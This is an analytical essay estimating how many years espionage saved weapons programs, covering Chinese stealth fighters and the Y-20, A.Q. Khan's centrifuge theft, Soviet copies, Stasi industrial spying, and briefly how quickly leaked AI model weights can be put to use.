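Chinese engines may still trail the best Western ones. According to The Aviationist (2025), the WS-15 might not match advanced French and European engines in performance or in the materials of its core and turbine blades. Janes reported that the Pentagon has listed the engine as a planned upgrade to the J-20. Newdick refers to a J-20A with WS-15s and says that four of the 14 frontline units appear to have the J-20A, but it is unclear how many of their aircraft already have the new engine. If the WS-15 was entering service by 2026, it came about 20 years after the F-22's engine, while the J-20 itself came only 12 years after the F-22.

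The J-35 program is less advanced. The land-based version, the J-35A, was first shown publicly in November 2024 at an air show in Zhuhai, where FlightGlobal noted its strong resemblance to the F-35. RUSI judged that the J-35 was almost certainly still in low-rate production in late 2025. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon's annual review that December listed the deployment of a new fifth-generation fighter, probably the J-35, among China's advances. The first aircraft had therefore reached Chinese forces by about then, but the initial batch was too small for the J-35 to count as a fielded weapon.

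China's older fighters have improved too. RUSI estimated that China would have around 450 J-16s, a Chinese development of the Su-27 family, by the end of 2025. RUSI's *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* (2020) had already concluded that China had gone from depending on Russian aircraft to surpassing Russia's own industry.

The production figures show that China can manufacture a stealth fighter in quantity, which the sceptics had reason to doubt in 2019, but none of this proves that the J-20 can match an F-22 in combat. General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over", though he admitted that the Americans had had little chance to assess it.

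China's success doesn't show that espionage was responsible, because purchases from Russia, two decades of large defense budgets and the experience Chinese engineers gained from earlier aircraft could also explain it.

### Estimates of the time saved

The most specific estimate is for engines. One former official thought Russian transfers and theft together had cut China's gap with the West from 20–30 years to 10–15, a reduction of between 5 and 20 years. The estimate does not separate what Russia sold from what spies stole, and some of the reduction would have come from China's own research. Stolen material probably accounts for a small share, given how long the WS-10 and WS-15 took even with Russian engines at hand.

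Another possible baseline is a December 2011 forecast by Saunders and Wiseman, who predicted that technical problems would probably delay the J-20's operational deployment until about 2020. The aircraft entered service around three years before that, or slightly earlier still by Newdick's date of late 2016. Those three years don't measure what theft saved, because the forecast was not for a program without espionage. Saunders and Wiseman knew that China was stealing aviation technology and expected it to rely on theft even more. They may have been too pessimistic about Chinese industry, or they may have had a later milestone than entry into service in mind. With about 50 relatively immature aircraft in 2020, China had only just begun to field the J-20 in useful numbers, so by that standard their forecast was quite good.

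As a rough comparison, the F-22 took eight years to go from first flight to service and the J-20 took six. If the stolen test plan and other files accounted for the entire difference, they saved two years. They may have saved less, because budget cuts slowed the F-22 and the J-20 entered service without its intended engine. But a less experienced industry might have needed more than eight years without help, so the saving could also have been larger. The two-year difference is therefore not an estimate of the time saved or a firm upper limit on it.

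The J-35 shows even less sign of time saved. The F-35 took about nine years to go from first flight to service, while the Chinese aircraft took at least 13, counting from the J-31's first flight. Besides any technical trouble, Shenyang, its manufacturer, initially developed the J-31 without a firm order from the Chinese military, and then redesigned it substantially. Stolen files may have saved Shenyang's engineers work during those years, but the company still needed a customer.

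The Y-20 is the most likely of the three aircraft to have gained time from stolen data. Su's group took the C-17 files in early 2010, three years before the Y-20's first flight, so engineers could still have used them in detailed design, testing and preparations for production. The two aircraft do the same job and look alike. AIN (2016), an aviation news publisher, says people have credited Su's data with helping China develop the Y-20. Business Insider says it is unclear whether the designers used the files, and Beijing denies stealing American technology for its weapons.

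China formally launched the Y-20 transport in 2007. It flew less than six years later and entered service after nine, almost exactly the pace at which the much more experienced American industry had developed the C-17 from 1985. China probably had help to keep up, as the Soviets did when they copied the B-29. But that help need not have come from espionage. Ukraine's Antonov company, which had built even larger transports, reportedly advised on the design, and the first Y-20s used an old Russian engine that engineers were still replacing with a Chinese one a decade later. *China expands Y-20B transport aircraft fleet* (Kadidal, Pardhi and Narayanan, 2026) describes official footage from June 2026 that showed ten of the re-engined version, the Y-20B.

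The C-17 files might have saved the Y-20 a year or two, but no public evidence separates their contribution from Antonov's or from the work of Chinese designers. For the J-20 and J-35, even a rough figure would be a guess. A defensible estimate would need Chinese records showing when the files reached the design teams, which tasks they shortened, and whether those tasks or something else, such as an engine, held up the aircraft.

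## Pakistan's uranium centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, left the Netherlands on December 15, 1975, with copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By his own account, Pakistan had a bomb ready nine years later. The effect of this theft is easier to test than that of most others, because more than a dozen other countries developed centrifuges without foreign help.

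### What Khan took

Khan had studied in Delft and Leuven, and in May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium that enriched uranium for British, West German and Dutch power stations. Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, reports that Khan visited the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance within a week of starting work.

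India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Almelo plant asked him to translate German documents on two advanced centrifuges. He had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of the British government's file on the affair, describes a long series of security failures. Khan was assigned work above his clearance because of a misunderstanding. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. The summary finds no sign in the file that he took the job to spy. However, Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started because he kept asking about matters outside his work.

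A secret Dutch report concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to the archive site Kernenergie in Nederland (2005). He may have taken less than he had access to, and Dutch prosecutors never obtained the documents he took to Pakistan.

Khan also took contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Pakistan had begun buying from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, four months before he left, through a physicist at its embassy in Belgium. Once home, Khan kept asking former colleagues and contractors for more information. He could still visit the Netherlands for several years, because officials did not realize how serious his actions were until 1979.

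### Why a drawing is not enough

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, which pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward and leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so to reach weapons grade, about 90 percent uranium-235, a plant passes the gas through a cascade, a large group of centrifuges joined by pipes.

Centrifuges in a plant have to spin day and night, while a laboratory centrifuge has to run only long enough for its designers to take measurements. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down. If each machine has a 99 percent chance of getting through a month without failing, a single machine will usually last for years, but all 64 machines in a small cascade have only about a 53 percent chance (0.99^64) of getting through the month. In a plant with 1,000 such machines,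 about ten will fail every month.

The factory therefore has to make a great many nearly identical parts, and the staff have to work out why machines fail and keep the gas flowing evenly while they replace the failed ones. Drawings show the shape of the parts, but people learn most of these skills through practice.

### From the theft to a usable bomb

Some of the later dates below come from an interview Khan gave to Pakistani television, which *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) summarizes.

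| Date | Milestone | Time since Khan left |
|---|---|---|
| December 1975 | Khan leaves the Netherlands | None |
| July 1976 | Bhutto gives him his own enrichment laboratory | 7 months |
| April 1978 | Pakistan first enriches uranium, to a low level | 2 years 4 months |
| About 1980 | The main plant at Kahuta begins operating | About 4 years |
| Early 1983 | Kahuta reaches 90 percent enrichment | About 7 years |
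| December 1984 | Khan tells Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that a bomb is ready | 9 years |
| May 1998 | Pakistan tests its first bombs | 22 years 5 months |

The conversion time was thus about seven years for the centrifuges and nine for a bomb, or about eight and ten if the count starts with the 16 days Khan spent on the German documents.

The dates of the last two milestones before the tests depend heavily on Khan's word. He has also claimed that Kahuta could make enough uranium for a bomb by 1982 and that a device was ready in August 1984, according to Henderson (2006), in *Assessing the Iranian Nuclear Threat with Reference to Pakistan's Experience*. But Laufer dates the first bomb's worth of uranium to the mid-1980s. Khan had a reason to prefer early dates, since his laboratory competed for credit with the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's first nuclear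 weapons.

Pakistan delayed its nuclear test for more than 13 years for political reasons. In Arab News' *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, a participant in the program recalls a meeting at which Zia's advisers decided against testing because the United States was supplying Pakistan with weapons and money during the war in Afghanistan.

### The case for a large saving

David Albright's *Peddling Peril* calls Khan's theft "history's most dangerous act of nuclear espionage". The historian William Burr, in *Maintain Impediments* (2019), ranks it among the most notorious setbacks to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Centrifuges matter so much because, as the Harvard nuclear expert Matthew Bunn says in the Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, "The hard part is getting the [fissile] material", meaning the uranium or plutonium that explodes.

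These judgments concern how serious the theft was, and none includes an estimate of the years it saved. The nearest official figures predate the theft. In 1960 and 1964, Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated how long various countries would need to build a centrifuge plant. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives the results. The table shows the 1964 estimates, with examples of each type of country from the 1960 study.

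| Type of country | Without American knowledge | With American knowledge | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as Sweden | 8 years | 5 years | 3 |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | About 9 years | About 7 years | About 2 |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment | No figure |

Pakistan in 1975 probably fell between the last two groups. It took seven years to produce weapons-grade uranium, which matches the forecast for an intermediate country with foreign knowledge and suggests that the theft saved about two years. But if Pakistan was closer to the non-industrial group, the theft made the whole program possible.

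### Kemp's comparison

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, challenged the idea that countries need foreign technology to build centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuges in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic one unaided. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he interviewed the technical directors of programs in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, for his research.

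Kemp gave many of the dates in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 book edited by Henry Sokolski. Fourteen of the 20 countries developed, without foreign assistance, a centrifuge suitable for making weapons material. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, counts 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.) Programs with known dates took 25 months on average to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production, give or take 11 months. The American and British teams of the early 1960s never had more than 15 technical staff and needed about 15 months. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people.

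Pakistan enriched its first uranium 28 months after Khan left the Netherlands, three months longer than Kemp's average for developing a machine. Counted from July 1976, when Khan got his own laboratory, it took 20 months, five months less than the average. Both differences are small given that the programs varied by 11 months either way, and the comparison is slightly inexact because Kemp's average runs to a machine ready for mass production, not to first enrichment. Still, neither count shows the large head start that a stolen design should have given.

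Kemp thinks the drawings probably slowed Pakistan down. They showed an advanced centrifuge that was much harder to make than the simple type most countries started with, and they lacked important manufacturing specifications. Pakistani engineers had to make compromises that removed the machine's advantages, and it performed worse than the centrifuges that independent programs usually built. Kemp's sources include a former head of the Pakistani program and its chief scientist. Their testimony warrants some caution because the program's leaders were rivals, but other evidence supports it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2006), Western officials said Pakistan had abandoned its first stolen design for another Urenco machine by around 1985.

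Kemp finds that only two of the countries that received foreign help, South Africa and Iraq, got help that was sound and early enough to give them a useful centrifuge capability sooner. Experienced German engineers helped both countries and could pass on tacit knowledge in person.

### What the comparison leaves out

Kemp's 25 months end when a centrifuge is ready for mass production, long before a plant has made enough uranium for a bomb. Union Carbide's engineers, the American team that succeeded in 15 months, even ran a small cascade. Yet in 1964, after that success, the company raised its estimate for a full plant in an industrial country from five years to eight. Pakistan took seven years to produce weapons-grade uranium, and almost five of those years came after it first enriched uranium.

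Khan's list of suppliers could have saved time in those later years even if his drawings did not. The National Security Archive reports that American officials realized in 1978 that Pakistan was moving quickly toward a centrifuge plant, thanks to equipment bought abroad that also had civilian uses. That December, according to the Wilson Center, the CIA warned that Pakistan might acquire "the main missing components". Pakistan was still short of parts three years after the theft, so knowing who made them was valuable.

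Pakistan needed specialized European suppliers largely because it had chosen the difficult European centrifuge in the drawings. A simpler one would have needed fewer foreign parts, so some of the time the supplier list saved only offset delays the drawings had caused.

Kemp's successful independents are also an imperfect baseline for Pakistan. Many were rich industrial countries such as Japan, Sweden and Italy. India, China and Brazil are closer matches, but the group's average doesn't show how long those three took. And because all 20 countries obtained centrifuges, their average doesn't measure the risk of failure. Jacques Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* suggests that this risk is large. Every early nuclear weapons project succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten later ones did, even though the technology had become easier to obtain.

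Kemp himself told MIT News that running a research program remains hard, and that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

### Libya's failure

Libya bought the technology that Pakistan had stolen, but Libya never enriched uranium with it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes the attempt, relying partly on Libyan statements that inspectors could not fully confirm.

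Libya began work on centrifuges in the early 1980s with the help of a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without producing a working one. In January 1984, Khan offered to sell Libya his technology, but a senior Libyan official thought it demanded too much of the country's science and industry. The Libyans bought centrifuge information from him between 1989 and 1991, and afterward felt they had overpaid.

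In 1997 Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges to Libya, along with parts for 200 more. Libya had successfully tested its first single machine by October 2000, roughly three years later. Kemp found that countries took an average of 25 months to develop a centrifuge from scratch. Libyan technicians then started building cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none by April 2002, when the government moved the equipment for security reasons.

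By then Libya was also buying a more advanced model. It eventually ordered 10,000 of them, along with a workshop of precision machine tools. Large shipments began arriving in December 2002, without the rotating parts. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying more components, and that December Libya gave up the program. Laufer puts Khan's reported earnings from Libya at more than $100 million.

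Libya lacked the capacity to absorb and use the technology it had bought. It took about three years to test one machine that had arrived already assembled. The need for secrecy must have slowed the work, and Libya might have got further if it had continued, but neither explains that delay.

Iran did better than Libya but was much slower than Pakistan. Henderson reports that Pakistani centrifuge parts began reaching Iran in 1989. In May 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to 4.8 percent, a level suitable for power stations. Henderson calls the long delay a mystery. Kemp attributes it to Khan's customers receiving incomplete information and the same troublesome design.

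### How much time Pakistan gained

The date of Pakistan's first bomb is a poor measure of how many years the theft saved, because China helped too. Henderson reports that in early 1984 China gave Khan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. If so, Pakistan could have had its first two bombs at about the same time even without a working centrifuge.

A country can trade stolen knowledge even when it struggles to use it, and Pakistan may have received the gift in exchange for sharing the stolen technology. According to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), Khan briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the stolen enrichment technology in September 1976, and Pakistan later helped build an enrichment plant in China. In return, China supplied uranium gas for Pakistan's centrifuges, among other benefits.

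Weapons-grade uranium is a better milestone, although the Chinese gas may have helped Pakistan reach it sooner too. Pakistan already had a centrifuge project before Khan's material arrived, so it would not have started from nothing without him. If its engineers could have built a simple centrifuge in about the usual time, the stolen drawings may have delayed them by some months, and the supplier list may have made up for that delay. Union Carbide's figures for an intermediate country suggest a gain of about two years. Espionage most likely had an effect between a small delay and a saving of two years.

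Pakistani engineers took a difficult centrifuge design with parts of the instructions missing and had it enriching uranium in 28 months. Unlike Libya, Pakistan could probably have built a simpler centrifuge without Khan's drawings, so the drawings probably did not save it many years.

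## What made some thefts pay off faster than others

Most of the well-supported savings are between one and three years, whether the state was copying a bomb, a bomber or a missile. The last column of the table below is a judgment of how well the evidence supports each figure.

| Program | What the state obtained, and when | First working copy | Fielded | Original's development | Years saved | Confidence |
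|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Implosion bomb design, 1945 | 1949 | 1951 or later | 3 years | 1 to 3 | Moderate |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Plans for the Classical Super, 1948 | None | Never, in the stolen form | 10 years, after a change of design | Some months on the 1953 bomb, none or a loss on the 1955 one | Low |
| Tu-4 bomber | Four B-29s, 1944 | 1947 | 1949 | 4 years | 1 to 3 | Low |
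| R-3S missile | Damaged Sidewinders, 1958 | 1959 | 1962 | About 8 years | 1 to 4 | Moderate |
| Pakistani centrifuges | Designs and a supplier list, 1975 | 1978 | 1983 | No figure | Between a small loss and 2 | Moderate |
| Soviet Zhuk radar | F-18 radar documents, about 1980 | 1986 | Never in Russia | No figure | None in service | Low |
| Chinese Y-20 transport | C-17 files, 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 10 years | Perhaps 1 or 2 | Very low |
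| Chinese J-20 fighter | Files on American stealth fighters, mainly 2009–12 | 2011 | 2017, in small numbers | About 20 years | No defensible figure | None |

The table counts Pakistan's centrifuges as fielded when they produced weapons-grade uranium. The Soviet Union interned the B-29s legally, but the table includes them because copying them posed the same problems as copying a stolen aircraft.

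Foreign designs saved time mainly in building the first working copy. The Tu-4 and the Sidewinder copy took less time to develop than the originals, and most of that saving came by the first flight or firing. Pakistan took less time to enrich its first uranium than it then took to reach weapons grade.

Tacit knowledge probably explains much of this pattern, since factories need it most when they start making copies in quantity. Lacking it slowed the Soviet programs to copy the B-29 and the Sidewinder, but both copies worked, even though nobody who had built the originals is known to have helped.

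Absorptive capacity has stronger support, because these cases include two pairs of states that had much the same technology. The Soviet Union fielded its copy of the Sidewinder in about a third of the time China needed to finish testing its own. Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuge technology that Libya later bought, but Libya never reached the point of enriching uranium.

### The critical path and state priority

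Most of the low figures arose because stolen information saved little time when a different step was holding up the program. The Soviet atomic bomb had to wait for plutonium, which limited how much time a stolen design could save. The hydrogen bomb papers arrived two years before the Soviet government ordered production of the fuel. The F-18 documents may have saved years of research on a radar, but that radar never entered Russian service. The J-20's developers did not get an engine from stolen files.

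The Tu-4 and R-3S programs each saved about two years, perhaps because a complete specimen includes whichever part would otherwise cause the delay. That part was the onboard equipment in the bomber and largely the heat seeker in the missile. A spy who delivers documents on only one component needs luck or a good briefing to pick the right one.

Whether the stolen design worked also mattered. The Classical Super is the only design in the table that had not worked for its original designers, and it is the most likely to have delayed the country that stole it.

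The effect of state priority is harder to judge, because high priority can speed up a copy and still reduce the years it saves. Stalin's backing sped up both the bomb and the Tu-4, but it would have sped up purely Soviet designs as well. If a copy takes four years and an unaided design takes six, doubling the pace of both cuts them to two and three years, and the saving falls from two years to one.

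Weapons with more parts did not take proportionally longer to copy. The B-29 had many more parts than the Sidewinder but took only about 50% longer. Stalin could put hundreds of factories to work at once on the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, so the extra parts added far more labor than time.

### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity matters far more today than it did in Stalin's time. They challenge the "advantage of backwardness", the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that a country that starts late can catch up quickly and cheaply by using what the leaders have already paid to develop. In their view, this works only if the latecomer can acquire the necessary factories and skills fairly easily and the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon is obsolete. They think growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

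The Gillis count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts might interfere with each other, and *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most parts never affect each other, so these totals greatly overstate the number of real problems, but they show why problems can grow faster than the number of parts. The B-29 had 105,000 parts, which suggests that part counts have grown less steeply since the 1940s than the Gillis' figures imply, at least for bombers.

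Software has grown even faster. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, an earlier article by Gilli and Gilli (2018), gave 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a relatively low error rate. At that rate, programmers would have to find and fix about 33,000 defects in the F-35's code.

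The Gillis also argue that absorptive capacity has become more specialized. Before the First World War, the same machine tools could make sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and car makers moved easily into making weapons. Rolls-Royce delivered a very reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering that business. A modern stealth aircraft needs precision that civilian factories rarely attempt. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch (3 millimeters) can make the plane visible to radar.

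Stolen information took longer to pay off when the country that stole it lacked the tools to use it, as happened with Soviet submarine propellers. The US Navy had developed propellers that made its submarines much quieter, and the spy ring of John Walker, a Navy officer, helped the Soviets learn how to manufacture them. But production required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had. In the early 1980s, they bought such machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

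### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The Gillis' second condition concerns know-how. Much early industrial knowledge was simple enough to write down as rules for others to follow. Ford let journalists publish the details of its assembly lines, which helped other industries adopt them. Today's weapons engineers rely on judgment and long rounds of testing to choose among a great many designs, materials and methods. An experienced engineer may recognize that one part will be easier to make than another but be unable to explain why.

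A defector from a large program could bring only a fraction of what the organization knows, which is not enough to pass on the whole design. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that stolen files may also be out of date, contain instructions that make no sense to outsiders, or not explain how to fit the components together. Even a perfect part can corrode faster than it should because of the metal next to it.

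The United States has had trouble copying its own work. When it needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material it had last made in the 1980s, few records remained and almost all the experts had left. Reproducing the material took ten years and more than $90 million. Because most of the records were also gone, it is unclear from this case how much of the trouble came from lost tacit knowledge.

The F-22 is a better test, because the United States presumably still had the designs. In 2017, six years after production stopped, the Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. That gives some idea of how much a country would still have to spend if it had every file. It does not show how long the work would take, or how much more a country without American suppliers and engineers would need.

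Japan's F-2 fighter suggests that even willing help may not be enough. Japan based it on the American F-16 after decades of working with the United States on weapons, and when Japan led the world in many areas of high technology. According to an assessment quoted by the Gillis, the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce.

### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters

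The Gillis test their theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with turbine engines and the firepower of two or three older ships. Germany had been building warships for little more than a decade. Its navy had known of the idea of an all-big-gun ship since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Its chief, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, opposed more capable ships because their cost might lose him political support.

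Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of armor from the German steelmaker Krupp were about as effective as eight inches from a British competitor. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British shells.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli judged in 2019 that China's J-20 fighter was still inferior to the American F-22 after two decades of work. They pointed to its weak engines, problems with its flight software, and small forward wings that made it easier to detect by radar. The J-20 fell short even though China seemed to have every advantage over imperial Germany. China's military spending rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, it attracted huge foreign investment, and it had Russian and Israeli technology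 as well as hacked American files.

They also found little sign that copying had saved money. They cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put China's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent. But those estimates give an advantage of 16 to 30 percent, which is still modest.

Germany did not copy much, which seriously weakens its half of the comparison. The Gillis themselves say that its navy had limited access to British technology and made little use of what it had. Krupp's steel was already excellent. The case shows that a strong industry could catch up quickly in 1910, but not that theft paid off quickly.

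The Gillis also count Germany's three to five years from the appearance of Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China's two decades from the start of its own program. Counting from the F-22's entry into service in 2005, China took 12 years. That is still much longer than Germany took, but all advanced weapons take longer to develop now. Britain designed and built the *Dreadnought* in about two years, less time than Germany needed to match it. The F-22 took about 20 years and the J-20 roughly the same, although China began with far less experience. Relative to how long the original took, China did better than Germany, unless the J-20's shortcomings mean it had not really caught up.

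The comparison therefore supports the claim that modern weapons are harder to build, but it is weaker evidence that imitation has lost its advantage. Testing the second claim would require knowing how long China would have taken without foreign technology.

### The critics, and China since 2019

Mauro Gilli told Gady that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however much a government wants them. He was responding to what he described as the most common objection to the theory, that a state with enough political will can find a way. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, he said, and its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

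The political scientist Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars whose views the Gillis criticized, had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that growing links between military and commercial technology might let armed forces quickly reverse-engineer each other's systems. The Gillis argue that a strong civilian industry is of limited help because many of the hardest technologies in a modern weapon, such as stealth, have no commercial use. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article later in 2019 in *Correspondence*, where the Gillis also replied (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

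Another critic, Robert Farley, pointed out that China trailed the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). This is hard to reconcile with a theory that relies so heavily on accumulated experience, because Russia had far more experience designing fighters than China did. Money, stolen data or purchased technology must have made up for some of the difference.

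The Gillis' pessimism about China has held up less well since 2019 than their theory. They wrote that engines were probably the Chinese aircraft industry's worst weakness, and noted that three of the four J-20s at a 2018 air show had gone back to Russian engines. The J-20 has since switched to Chinese engines, and its yearly production has grown about sixfold.

The Gillis said that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it was bound to fail. Catching up did take China more than 20 years and enormous spending. Its success shows that the barriers were lower than the Gillis expected, but not whether theft helped to overcome them.

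An air force also has to learn how to use what it has copied. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analysis found that China sees advanced technology as the foundation of American success with stealth. The analysis credits how the Americans combined stealth with the rest of their air operations. The US Air Force has an interest in crediting its own methods, but the point is plausible because pilots and planners also build up tacit knowledge, and hackers cannot get much of it from an aircraft's design files.

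### East Germany's industrial espionage

The best statistical evidence comes from civilian industry. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West, mostly from West Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate what the spying was worth, and a 2017 working paper of the same title by Glitz and Meyersson describes the data. Nearly 3,000 informants supplied 189,725 items between 1968 and 1989, and Stasi evaluators labeled each one with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors.

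They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, which is its output relative to the capital and labor it uses:

productivity = output ÷ (capital^0.33 × labor^0.67)

For each sector, the working paper compares the information received over three years with the change in the gap between West and East German productivity over the next three:

change in gap = *ρ* × (items received ÷ sector's output) + other factors

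A negative *ρ* means the gap tended to narrow after the spies sent more information. The other factors include the size of the gap at the start, lasting differences between sectors, and patents, which roughly measure each country's own research.

The published study finds that East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War without espionage. That means spying raised it by about 15 percent, the figure in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), which puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper's estimates were less than half as large, at about 6 percent and 4.6 billion euros. The benefit looks real, but its estimated size depends heavily on how it is calculated.

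To check whether the Stasi had sent spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, Glitz and Meyersson looked at changes in the flow of information that probably had little to do with strategy, such as informants who stopped reporting because they had retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect of espionage was larger when they used these changes. The same information did not predict a narrower gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had not received it.

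The sectors closest to the West German level gained the most. In the working paper, the effect was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the largest gap, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence for absorptive capacity, but the most advanced sectors did not necessarily save the most years, since they might have made the same improvements fairly soon on their own.

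Electronics and computers accounted for about two-thirds of the items, but East Germany still fell further behind in that sector. West German productivity there was 376 percent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. The working paper estimates that the gap would have reached 562 percent without espionage.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. Of the items the Stasi rated for quality, it called only 2.8 percent "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. Items of average value had no detectable effect. The ratings were an imperfect guide, because some low-rated items also seem to have helped.

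Spying also partly replaced research in East Germany. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, so theft may have weakened the skills the country needed to use what it stole.

East German productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year on average. At that rate, the gain reported in the published paper equals roughly nine years of growth, and the gain in the working paper roughly four. Neither figure is directly comparable to the two years saved on a missile, because East Germany needed two decades and more than 150,000 items of information to achieve the gain. East Germany was also a planned economy under a Western trade embargo. A country that can buy technology openly, or hire the people who understand it, would probably gain less from stealing it.

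### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

Eight programs are too few to separate five explanations. Five of the eight were Soviet, and three of those began under Stalin, so their priority, secrecy and industrial skills were often similar. The newest cases involve the most complex weapons but have the weakest evidence, so this table cannot show whether theft has saved less time as weapons have become more complex.

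Historians also tend to write about thefts that produced results. Suppose 20 thefts out of 100 save two years each and the other 80 save no time. The average saving is 0.4 years. If histories cover every success but only one failure in ten, readers will see 20 successes and eight failures, with an average saving of about 1.4 years.

Unproductive thefts were common. In the late 1970s, Soviet industry used only about a fifth of the technical documents its collectors acquired. Some successful thefts must also have stayed secret, which would bias the record in the other direction. The Stasi database largely avoids both biases because it lists what the spies sent whether or not anyone used it.

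Every estimate of years saved depends on how long the program would have taken without the theft, which more cases would not tell us. States also choose what to steal, and often choose technology their own engineers are already working on. Tupolev had started designing a heavy bomber when the B-29s landed, and Pakistan had a centrifuge project before Khan came home. In such cases the state might have built the weapon fairly soon anyway, which would keep the saving small.

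## How quickly a copied AI model can be put to use

The Soviet copy of the Sidewinder took a little over three years to enter service, and the copy of the B-29 took about five. When the weights of a Meta language model leaked in 2023, outsiders were running it on a laptop about a week later. Soviet engineers had to build a new missile from the wreckage of old ones, but a copied model doesn't need to be rebuilt because its files are identical to the originals.

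### Training a model and running it

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The weights are the numbers the calculation uses, and they start out random. In training, a computer runs the model on existing text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

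Running a model, also called inference, uses the finished weights without changing them. The software predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

By a common approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and running takes about two per weight for each token produced. For a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text:

training computation ÷ computation per token produced ≈ 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

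Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as having it write 30 trillion. The American research organization RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such models costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At those prices, the training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost.

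### What a holder needs besides the files

RAND lists only two other requirements for using a copied model: enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is the plan of the model's calculation, including the number of layers and which weights apply at each step. RAND thinks an outsider might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

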